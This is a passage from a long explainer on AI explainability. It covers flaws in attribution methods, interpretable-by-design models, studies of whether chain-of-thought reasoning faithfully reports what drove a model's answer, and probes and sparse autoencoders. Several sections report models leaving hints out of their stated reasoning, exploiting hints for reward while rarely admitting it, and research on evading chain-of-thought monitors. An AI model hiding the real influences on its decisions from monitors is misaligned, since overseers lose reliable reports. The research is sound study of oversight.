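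Attribution methods can also fail when nobody is trying to deceive. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting with the upper layers, nearest the output, and compared the attribution maps before and after. The maps from plain gradients changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same map even after the upper layers were random. Such a map can outline the object in a photograph convincingly without being faithful to the model.

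*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a controlled study in which attribution methods favoured visually striking parts of an image, whether or not those parts carried information about the correct label. The methods did this even for features that were absent from the training images. Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Disagreement alone doesn't prove that any of the methods is wrong, since methods that measure different things should disagree, but it means a company could choose the method with the most convenient ranking.

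### Inputs that cancel noise

A score can describe the model accurately and still mislead people about the world. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model predicts the disease better if it subtracts the part of the reading due to age. Age is then a suppressor variable, an input that improves predictions even though it is unrelated to the outcome.

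A simple version, adapted from one of their examples, shows what the scores look like. Let y be the part of blood pressure that determines the disease and a the part due to age. The two are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The model receives the reading x₁ = y + a and the age term x₂ = a, and it calculates

f = x₁ − x₂ = y

This model is perfectly accurate. For a patient with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, the output is 1, and the scores are:

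| Method | Blood pressure | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +1 | −1 |
| Interventional Shapley | +3 | −2 |
| Conditional Shapley | +1.25 | −0.25 |

Every method gives age a negative score. The interventional score correctly describes the model, because if a clerk enters an age term of 0 instead of 2 and leaves the blood pressure alone, the output rises by 2. But a doctor who concluded that old age protects against the disease would be wrong. The model's average output is the same for older and younger patients. If this patient grew older, both inputs would rise and the output would stay the same. Haufe and colleagues use cases like this to question whether "the model uses this feature" has a clear meaning.

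The problem matters in audits for discrimination. A high score for sex in a hiring model might mean that the model penalises women, or that it is correcting another input that sex distorts. Auditors cannot tell which from the score alone, so they also need to know how the inputs are related to each other and to job performance.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives the scores that common methods give in a two-input case of this kind. Haufe and colleagues list gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and both versions of SHAP among the methods that assign importance to suppressors. A common check on an attribution is to delete the top-ranked inputs and see whether the model's accuracy falls. Here the misleading reading would pass this check, because deleting age does make the predictions worse.

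One remedy, called Pattern, measures how each input on its own varies with the model's output. In the example, the covariance with the output is 1 for blood pressure and 0 for age, so age gets no credit. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) extend the idea to non-linear models in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. Their method, PatternLocal, similarly converts the weights of a local linear approximation such as LIME's. On a benchmark of images with known answers, it credited irrelevant inputs less often than the other methods they tested. PatternLocal is better suited to a researcher looking for signs of disease than to an engineer worried about data-entry errors, who needs to know that a wrong age would change the output.

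### When scores carry no information

People often use attributions to predict what a model would do if an input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large class of methods, these predictions can be no better than guessing. The main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output over some baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each take one input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

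The reason is easiest to see with one input, where completeness fixes the score at f(x) minus the average output. Suppose a model gives an applicant an approval rating of 0.6 based on income, and the average rating is 0.5. Income gets a score of +0.1 whether the rating rises or falls with income at that point, so the applicant can't tell from the score whether a higher income would help. A score of zero is also ambiguous, because the output may simply equal the average. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took near-zero Shapley values as a sign that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the results.

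The theorem applies under two assumptions. Around the case in question, the input must be able to vary continuously, and the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any local behaviour in question with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, a condition that neural networks of reasonable size meet. Given any two local behaviours, such as "rises with income" and "falls with income", and any rule for choosing between them from the scores,

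specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the rule's guaranteed rate of correct answers when the first behaviour is present, and specificity is its guaranteed rate when the second is present. A coin toss achieves 0.5 on both, and no rule can offer a better trade-off. The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and changes it elsewhere to give the score any desired value.

These are worst-case guarantees, so trained models might be better behaved than the theorem requires. The researchers tested this on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approvals, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each and moved single inputs up and down by as much as 10% of their range to measure how the networks behaved. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every test, both at predicting which direction of change would raise the output and at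 finding the inputs it was most sensitive to. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but all the methods were near chance on images.

Running the model again is more reliable. Suppose the output can change at most L times as fast as the input, and the analyst wants to detect an effect of size ε within a distance δ of the original value. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n random trials will find it with a probability of at least

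1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and will never report an effect that isn't there. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials give a probability of 92%. The cost grows quickly when inputs have to change together, and for ten of them the researchers estimate about 20,000 trials for a probability above 90%.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask the more basic question of whether an explanation rules out anything about the model's other decisions. They start with every model the user considers possible and keep those that make the observed prediction. From these, they keep only the models that would also receive the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if this second step reduces the number of output patterns the models can produce on some random sample of other cases.

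| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even one with limited slopes | a function with limited slopes that change at a limited rate |
| Interventional SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Rule that holds for most similar cases | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
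| Example of a changed input that gets the other decision | a deep tree or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth, or a function that changes at a limited rate |

A rule without exceptions is informative even for deep trees, because it gives the decision for every input in a region. A changed input that is guaranteed to be the nearest one with a different decision is also informative, because every closer input must get the original decision.

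One result concerns additive models, which sum separate functions of single inputs, f(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d). Interventional SHAP describes these models correctly, since it scores each input as exactly gⱼ(xⱼ) minus that function's average. The scores are still uninformative if the functions can be arbitrarily jagged, because a correct score at one income gives no information about the score at an income a dollar higher.

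An explanation counts as "informative" here if it rules out some behaviour in a tiny neighbourhood. This is a weak requirement, so failing it is a serious defect, and an explanation that meets it may still not be useful. The proofs also allow for every model in a class, including many that training would never produce. Günther and colleagues suggest publishing explanations with evidence of the model's stability, such as a limit on how fast its slopes can change near the applicant. A lender that can't provide such a limit can let the applicant submit changed applications to the model.

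### Rankings as statistics

In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) defend a more modest use of these methods. They argue that an attribution is a statistic that summarises a complicated function with a few numbers, much as an average income summarises a population. An average income is useful even though it doesn't explain why anyone is poor. Likewise, an attribution doesn't need a causal story to be legitimate, but it does need an interpretation, meaning a clear connection to a question someone might ask.

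By this standard they accept counterfactual explanations, which answer "what would have to change for a different decision?", but find that most feature attributions fall short, because "which inputs were important?" is too vague to favour one formula over another. Mathematicians trusted the formal definition of computability partly because several independent definitions turned out to be equivalent, whereas attempts to define importance have produced conflicting rankings.

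Under this defence, an attribution provides only a small part of what people want from it. An interventional Shapley value is a precisely defined average change in output, and an analyst can report it as such without calling it the reason for the decision. Bordt and colleagues also advise against using attributions where a direct measure exists. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender approves two groups at different rates should compare the approval rates.

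### Explanation without causes

Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, goes further and argues that explanations of a model's outputs are not strictly causal. A computer running a model is a physical system with causes and effects, but the model itself, on his view, is a mathematical object that many computers can implement. A faulty chip could make one of those computers produce a different output without changing the model. The model's output depends on its input the way a sum depends on the numbers added.

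Buijsman explains an output by describing how it would have differed with another input. Changing an input meets the usual philosophical conditions for an intervention, except the requirement that the relation be causal. Causes explain effects and not the reverse, but mathematical dependence can hold in both directions, and existing software can work out which input would produce a desired output. Buijsman answers that every implementation must process the input before it can produce the output, and that this order gives the explanation its direction.

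Buijsman's account doesn't support explanations that merely report correlations. For f = x₁, no change to x₂ would alter the output, so x₂ doesn't explain the output on his view or on a causal one. Its conditional score of 0.25 is still useful for prediction. In practice, Buijsman and someone who calls the inputs causes would both test an input by changing it and running the model.

The two views differ more over explanations that cite a mathematical constraint, and Buijsman's example is a conflict between definitions of fairness. Suppose 80% of one group of applicants and 60% of another would repay a loan. A model treats the groups alike in one sense: in both, it approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not. Its approval rates are then

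first group: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%
second group: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62%

The gap equals the difference in repayment rates (0.2) multiplied by the difference between the approval rates for good and bad borrowers (0.7). It disappears only if the groups repay at the same rate or the model approves both kinds of borrower equally often. This explains why no useful model could equalise all three rates for these groups. The explanation involves no inputs or internal mechanisms, and it doesn't show why a particular applicant was refused.

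### From the model to the world

Scientists often train a model on data about a disease or an economy, rank its inputs, and treat the top-ranked ones as a discovery. The usual justification is that the model predicts well and the explanation is faithful to it. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that even perfect accuracy and faithfulness would not establish how the phenomenon works. Accuracy measures how well the model's outputs match real outcomes, and faithfulness measures how well the explanation matches the model, but neither measures whether the model works the way the phenomenon does.

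The blood pressure model illustrates Oh and Jin's point, since its predictions are perfect and its slopes describe it exactly, yet age has no connection with the disease. According to Oh and Jin, this combination of accurate predictions and an exact description can offer at most a hypothesis worth testing, and even that requires outside support. A researcher who sees the negative score for age might propose that age protects against the disease or that it distorts the blood pressure reading. Existing medical knowledge supports the second explanation more strongly, and an experiment could test it.

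### Models that are interpretable by design

Cynthia Rudin went further in 2019. She argued that people making high-stakes decisions should stop explaining black-box models after the fact and use models that humans can read directly, such as short decision trees, scoring systems with a few whole-number points, and additive models whose curves fit on a page. Afroogh and colleagues give a similar reason for doubting post-hoc explanations. They argue that a simpler model that matched the original completely would make the original unnecessary, and that one that doesn't match completely must be wrong somewhere.

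The theorems above strengthen her case, because local explanations are informative when the model is known to be simple. With an additive model, an applicant can see the whole curve for income and read off the effect of any change, whereas a Shapley value gives only one point on that curve. Bordt and colleagues note that even a readable model leaves some questions open. Its curves don't show whether it would discriminate against a group once in use, because that also depends on who applies.

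Haufe and colleagues object that readable models can be misread in the same way as any others. Even with a formula as simple as f = x₁ − x₂, a reader who doesn't know how blood pressure varies with age will misinterpret the minus sign. This objection applies to conclusions about the disease, but the formula still fully explains how the model reached its output.

A bigger obstacle is that nobody can write a capable language model as a short formula. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports an attempt by the company Guide Labs to build some of the structure in during training. Their eight-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, passes its activations through a layer of concepts before it scores possible words. It learned these concepts from text labelled with a vocabulary of more than 33,000. Each word's score is an exact sum of contributions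 from the concepts and from a remainder that the vocabulary doesn't cover. Guide Labs also trained the model to recognise missing words, so removing a word to measure its effect doesn't produce an unfamiliar input, as it can with LIME or SHAP.

Guide Labs reports that the model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In its experiments, the concept layer reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. However, the exact sum covers only the last step. It can show that a concept such as financial risk contributed to the word "refuse", but the layers that detected financial risk in the application are still an ordinary neural network.

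## The model's own account of its reasoning

Gemma wrote its reasons for refusing the vacation loan in plain English, so they look more like an explanation than a list of scores does. Many researchers treat such text as an explanation. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that, of 1,000 recent papers that built a chain of thought into a model or dataset, 244 also treated it as a way to interpret the model. In medical AI, 16 of 42 papers did.

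This trust has some basis, because the sentence calling the vacation a red flag was part of the input from which Gemma computed its decision. But the application was also part of that input, and the model may have responded directly to its casual wording, whatever it had written in between. Alternatively, the casual wording may have made the model more likely to write that a vacation is a poor reason to borrow. In that case, the sentence did lead to the refusal, but nobody reading it would learn that the casual wording had led to it.

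The text may also have had no effect, because the model would have refused without it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists such rationalisation as one source of unfaithful reasoning, along with text that helps the model compute without describing the computation and text that carries information in a hidden code.

### Reasons given after the answer

An explanation that a model writes after its answer cannot have helped cause that answer. For example, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One estimated the sum and the other worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1.

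Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written. Those explanations didn't show how to add inside a neural network, so Claude developed its own method. Its answer to the researchers therefore correctly described a way to add 36 and 59, but apparently not the way it had used. Some doubt remains because the tracing method captures only a fraction of Claude's computation.

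*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports a test in which researchers controlled the cause by inserting a thought, such as "I should avoid Lincoln", into a model's reasoning. The inserted thoughts reliably changed the output, but most models seldom mentioned them in their explanations, and almost never mentioned extreme ones. Even Qwen3-235B, which disclosed plausible thoughts more often, disclosed extreme ones only 17.9% of the time. An investigator could have found the cause in the original reasoning, but would usually have missed it by relying on the model's later explanation.

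### Planting a hint

The most common test of reasoning written before the answer also plants a known cause, but in the prompt. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that points to one option, and keep the cases where the model switched to that option. They then calculate

disclosure rate = switches where the reasoning mentions the hint / all switches

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Some of their prompts included an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and in others the position of the correct answers to the example questions followed a pattern. These features changed the models' answers, but the reasoning did not mention them. According to the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, this result refutes a simple causal picture in which the question produces the reasoning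 and the reasoning alone produces the answer.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the best-known later version, which Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and information the model was not supposed to have. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not indicate that the reasoning discloses the hint. In a separate experiment, models learned to exploit hints for reward through reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outcomes), but their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

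Young repeated the hint test on 12 models whose weights are publicly available. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of the six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Disclosure ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied by hint, with models mentioning only 35.5% of the hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9% of those that appealed to a user's opinion. A model's family and training method predicted its disclosure rate better than its size did.

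These rates also depend on how researchers decide what counts as a mention. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints based on a user's opinion, agreement between two of the methods was barely better than chance. A gap of a few points between two models in different studies may therefore result only from the choice of classification method.

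The part of the record that the investigator sees makes a larger difference. Many models write a long draft, often called thinking, and then a shorter reply for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched both for references to the hint in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the answer:

| | Reply mentions the hint | Reply omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
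| Thinking omits the hint | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the replies would have missed the hint in about two thirds of these cases, and someone who read the thinking would have missed it in about one eighth. The keyword search counted any reference to the hint, even if the model did not write that the hint had influenced it.

### Cutting or corrupting the text

Hint tests look for causes that the text omits. Researchers test whether the text affects the answer by changing the text and seeing whether the answer changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it. They found that the answers depended heavily on the text in some tasks and very little in others.

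They also reported that a 13-billion-parameter model relied on its reasoning more than smaller or larger models did. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* re-examines that result. Its title expresses the worry that a low score for reliance may simply mean the model is good at the task, since a model that can answer a question unaided doesn't need the written reasoning.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used truncation to find the point at which a model settles on its answer. They cut the reasoning after each sentence in turn, made the model answer immediately, and recorded its confidence. With pᵢ for the confidence after i sentences, the commitment boundary is the sentence that produces the biggest jump:

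i* = the i that maximises pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

In gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, the biggest jump was typically 4.6 times the size of the next biggest, which suggests that the answer usually formed suddenly. The boundary came 43% to 68% of the way through the model's reasoning, depending on the benchmark, but only 13% to 23% of the way through for a Gemma 4 model. The text after the boundary often contained phrases that suggested doubt or checking, even though the answer had already settled.

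As a further check, the researchers altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary and removed the later text, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they instead altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it kept its answer in 95%. With half the numbers altered, these figures fell to 27% and 72%. The later text therefore had some effect, since altering half its numbers changed more than a quarter of the answers. The study excluded problems that the model could solve without reasoning, so the early text was bound to matter in the remaining cases.

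Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for the same pattern in the activations. They used the logit lens, which applies a model's final word-scoring step to its earlier layers, to see when the correct answer became probable internally. They compared this with when the answer first appeared in the text. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, the two measures agreed at 61.9% of steps on average, but the figure ranged from 4.4% to 91.6% depending on the model and benchmark. Of the mismatches they detected, 58.0% were steps where the text continued after the internal signal had stopped changing. Replacing the text of such steps barely changed accuracy.

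This measure tracks the probability of the correct answer, so it cannot show when a model settles on a wrong one. It also counts an answer as stated once its wording appears in the text, even if the model is only considering it. The result is better evidence of when answers form than of whether the stated reasons are true.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of individual steps in a different way. Before and after each step, they had the model continue its reasoning afresh about 50 times and counted how often it reached its original answer. If V(s) is that share from the text s so far, and Q(s, a) is the share after adding step a, the importance of the step is

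A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

In one geometry problem, the model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup", which didn't change the share. Later it wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", and the share rose from about 52% to about 94%. The sentences read alike, but only the second helped the model find its mistake. When Du and colleagues asked language models to identify the important steps by reading, the more capable ones beat a simple baseline but were still well below the best accuracy possible given the noise in the measurements. Training a model to identify these steps helped a lot when the final answer was wrong and much less when it was right. An investigator who picks out the decisive sentence by reading may well choose the wrong one.

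A step can score zero on this measure and still have been necessary, because the model may write an equivalent step in different words when it continues afresh. Truncation prevents this by forcing an immediate answer, so the two methods can give different results for the same sentence.

### Three conditions for faithful reasoning

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, bring these tests into one framework. With P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer, they argue that information relevant to the answer should flow from P to C to A, without a shortcut from P to A. This gives three conditions:

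- **Sufficiency:** H(A | C) is low. Someone who has read the reasoning has little uncertainty left about the answer.
- **Completeness:** I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. Once someone has read the reasoning, the prompt adds almost nothing to their ability to predict the answer, so there is no shortcut.
- **Necessity:** A depends causally on C. Changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Reasoning can meet one condition and fail another. A model might decide directly from the application and then write a convincing justification. That justification would predict the answer perfectly, but editing it wouldn't change the answer. Or the reasoning might affect the decision while the applicant's name also affected it without passing through the reasoning. Transcripts alone can't establish that the reasoning was necessary, because necessity concerns what happens when someone changes the text.

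Jia and colleagues estimate completeness and necessity by blocking the answer's access to the prompt or to the reasoning, or by calculating how sensitive the answer is to each. They checked their measures on two models, using only answers that a hint had changed. Qwen3-8B mentioned the hint in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The sensitivity measures ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, as expected, but the necessity measure based on blocking the reasoning reversed the order. A measure would rank two models correctly half the time by chance, so this result is weak support for the measures that succeeded.

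Meeting the conditions establishes that the decision went through the text, but not that the text names everything that shaped it. Suppose that for 60% of casually worded applications and 40% of formal ones, a model writes that a vacation is a red flag and refuses. For the rest, it writes that the applicant's finances outweigh the concern and approves. Editing that sentence reverses the decision. All three conditions hold, since H(A | C) and I(P; A | C) are both zero and the answer depends on the text. Yet casual wording raises the refusal rate by 20 percentage points, and the reasoning never mentions the wording.

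### When the task cannot be done without the text

Some researchers think hint tests make reasoning look less informative than it is. Part of their argument is based on how language models compute. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of successive operations before producing each word. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a task needs more steps than this, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Some trace of the work must then appear in the text, although a person may not be able to understand it.

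Emmons and colleagues made this argument in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They noted that earlier failures involved tasks the models could do without reasoning, so the text could have rationalised an answer the model had already computed. In their own experiments the models needed the text, and *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting success at monitoring as perfect or nearly perfect.

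METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) provides the most evidence for this view. METR tested three of Anthropic's hints and found them so simple that the models could identify the answer without writing anything. One was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty, including one that gave the answer as 4,002 plus the length of a Latin phrase. It attached them to mathematics questions that had whole-number answers and that the models had got wrong in all ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly meant that the model had used the clue.

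METR counts a model's reasoning as faithful if the model either shows its main steps or mentions the clue, a standard it calls relaxed faithfulness. In 21,272 runs where the clue was too complex for the model to use without reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly failed this standard. Anthropic's test is stricter and requires the model to mention that it used the clue. By that standard, the models remained unreliable even when the clues were complex.

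METR also asked another model, OpenAI's o3, to judge whether a clue had been used. o3 saw the question, reasoning and answer, but not the prompt. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. Even for the simplest clues, which models often failed to mention, it identified about 99% of the runs that used one. A reader can therefore sometimes infer a cause from reasoning that doesn't mention it.

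These results come from favourable conditions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many clues more than 85% of the time, so METR used an unnatural prompt to make models follow them, which may also have made the models more likely to mention the clues. Reasoning that reaches the answer to a hard problem without solving it also looks odd, whereas a biased loan refusal can look the same as a fair one.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes a related objection, that hint tests classify some reasoning as unfaithful when it is only incomplete. What an incomplete account includes may be true, but the account is little help to an applicant if it omits the influence they want to contest.

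Bürger and colleagues tested whether necessary reasoning can still leave out an important influence. They gave Qwen3-8B patients' details and asked it to choose among ten thyroid diagnoses. They kept the cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning, which ruled out rationalisation. They then sampled the reasoning at least 1,000 times with a detail such as the patient's sex included, and at least 1,000 times with it removed. If p₁ is the rate of correct diagnoses with the detail and p₀ the rate without it, then at least a share

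R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the correct diagnoses made with the detail must have depended on it, assuming that including it doesn't reduce the number the model would have got right anyway. For example, if the model is right 50% of the time with the detail and 40% without it, R is 20%.

The average R was 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for a field labelled "query on thyroxine", yet the reasoning almost never cited either as a factor. The researchers also kept the reasoning the model had written without each detail and added the detail only after the model had reached an answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence therefore went through the written reasoning without being stated there, as in the invented red-flag example.

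The findings of METR and Bürger and colleagues are compatible. METR's complex clues took several written steps to decode, so the decoding appeared in the model's reasoning. The thyroid diagnosis also needed written steps, and the patient's sex affected it mostly through them, but sex may have influenced steps about other matters without needing any of its own. Bürger and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that written reasoning reliably reveals a factor's influence when using that factor requires a long enough series of steps of its own. If they are right, the reasoning of a lender's model is more likely to reveal a complicated calculation of what an applicant can afford than the influence of a name or a casual tone.

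Their test describes groups of responses and cannot show whether a particular response depended on the detail. In the example with rates of 50% and 40%, about 50 of 100 responses with the detail would be correct, and at least 10 of those would have depended on it, but the two rates do not show which ones.

### Automatic detection

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces VERITAS, a detector that tries to judge whether an individual piece of reasoning is faithful. It uses the model's activations as well as its text. A tool called the Jacobian lens translates the activations at each layer into words that they make the model more likely to write later. The researchers compared pairs of faithful and unfaithful reasoning on the same question to find the words that best distinguished them at each layer and stage of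 the text. A simple classifier then scores new reasoning by how strongly its activations match those words and how the match changes over the course of the text.

The researchers report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful reasoning, so guessing scores 0.5. Over five datasets, VERITAS averaged 0.749 with Qwen3, compared with 0.655 for the best alternative, and 0.737 with Llama 3.1, compared with 0.644. A language model that judged Qwen3's reasoning from the text alone averaged about 0.575. Results varied between datasets, and a slightly simpler version of VERITAS scored 0.831 on one benchmark but 0.603 on a set of biology questions.

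An accuracy of about 0.75 is too low to settle a dispute over one decision. Suppose the detector is right 75% of the time on both faithful and unfaithful texts, and that 20 out of 100 texts are unfaithful. It would flag 15 of the unfaithful texts and 20 of the 80 faithful ones, so most of its alarms would be false. An alarm also shows only an association between the activations and those that accompanied unfaithful reasoning in the training examples. It doesn't identify what the text left out.

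Developers could help by publishing test results for each model, but *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that methods for making reasoning more faithful target particular measures, and that gains on one may not carry over to others.

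### What a mention and a silence show

A factor that appears in the reasoning before the answer was part of the text from which the model computed its decision. It could therefore have affected the decision, but its appearance doesn't show that it did. Models often repeat all the details of a case before reasoning about them, so Bürger and colleagues counted a detail only when the model used it in an argument. This is still a judgement about the text, not about what caused the decision. A model that wrote that it relied on every detail would get a perfect score on their test, because the test penalises only omissions.

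Hint studies have the same limitation. They take answers that a hint changed and count how often the model mentioned the hint, so they don't measure how often a factor that the model mentions had any influence on its answer. Gemma, for instance, mentioned the discretionary spending even for the version of the loan application that it approved. Similar caution applies when an agent writes that it believes it is being tested, as a later section on the 2026 incidents discusses.

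If a model doesn't mention a factor, that is better evidence that the factor played no part when the model usually mentions factors of that kind that affect its answers. In Young's tests, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale failed to mention about 10% of the hints that changed its answers, and Seed-1.6-Flash about 60%, so an omission by DeepSeek is much better evidence that a hint played no part. A later section converts such rates into probabilities. An omission is also stronger evidence when using the factor would have required several written steps, and weaker when the investigator has only the final reply. Gemma didn't mention the casual wording of the vacation loan, but this is almost no evidence that the wording played no part, because the model hardly ever cited tone, even in pairs where its decision flipped.

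## Reading the model's internal activations

An investigator who has a copy of Gemma can also look for the casual wording of the vacation loan in the model's activations, which are unlabelled numbers. Probes, sparse autoencoders and vocabulary readouts turn these numbers into labels or words. They can show that a layer contains certain information, but not that the model used it in its decision. They can also produce convincing labels for an untrained network.

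### Probes

To build a probe for casual wording, an investigator runs the model on applications already labelled casual or formal and saves the activations h from one layer. Software then finds the weights w and the constant b for which

P(casual | h) = σ(w · h + b)

is as high as possible for the casual applications and as low as possible for the formal ones. Here w · h is a weighted sum of the activations, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The investigator then checks the probe on applications that played no part in the fitting.

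The person who chose the probe's examples also chose its label, and the label may be wrong. If most of the casual applications ask for vacation loans, the probe may be detecting vacations instead. A probe's accuracy can also vary a lot between datasets. Wang and colleagues' probe for unfaithful reasoning, which used Qwen3's activations midway through the text, had a balanced accuracy of 0.758 on one benchmark and 0.461, worse than guessing, on another.

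Even an accurate probe for the right property doesn't show that the model uses that property. Suppose a layer holds only two numbers, the applicant's debt ratio d and the casualness of the wording c, and the later layers calculate a refusal score s = d. A probe with weights (0, 1) reads c perfectly, but changing c has no effect on s.

This can easily happen in a language model because each layer adds its results to a running list that all later layers can read. Information about the input can stay on that list even if no later layer uses it. In 2021, Ravichander and colleagues showed that probes can recover features that a model inherited from its word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words at the input), even if the model doesn't use those features in its task.

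### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder searches for recurring patterns, called features, without any labels. It relies on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than a layer has numbers by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few at a time. The autoencoder therefore approximates an activation x as a sum of a few directions dⱼ from a large dictionary:

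x ≈ x̂ = Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

The strengths zⱼ are mostly zero. An encoder calculates them from x, and training adjusts the encoder and the directions to minimise

E[ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ|zⱼ| ]

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many features, and λ sets the balance between them.

The resulting features are numbered but have no labels. To label one, researchers usually collect the passages where it is most active and ask a language model what they have in common. A feature that is active on "beach", "flights" and "two weeks off" might get the label "vacations". A language model then uses the label to predict where the feature is active, and the accuracy of its predictions is the feature's interpretability score. The label and the score are both based on the text where the feature is active, so neither shows how the feature affects the model's output.

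Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of the directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as researchers find in practice, four autoencoder designs all reconstructed about 71% of the variance. Three of the designs found only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all common ones, and the fourth found 43%. When all directions were equally common, the fourth design found 99.9% of them, while one of the others found 3 out of 3,200 and still reconstructed about 67% of the variance. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the directions an autoencoder finds match the concepts in the network.

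### Words from the vocabulary

A vocabulary readout translates activations into words the model could write. Li and colleagues used one such readout, the logit lens, to see when answers formed. It often produces gibberish in early layers because those layers arrange information differently from the last layer.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, here showing how much each number in the final layer changes when someone slightly changes each number in an earlier layer ℓ. The lens averages these tables over 1,000 prompts:

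J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average covers every position t and every position t′ from t onwards, so it includes effects on words the model has yet to write. To read an activation h_ℓ, the researcher multiplies it by this table and applies the model's usual word-scoring step:

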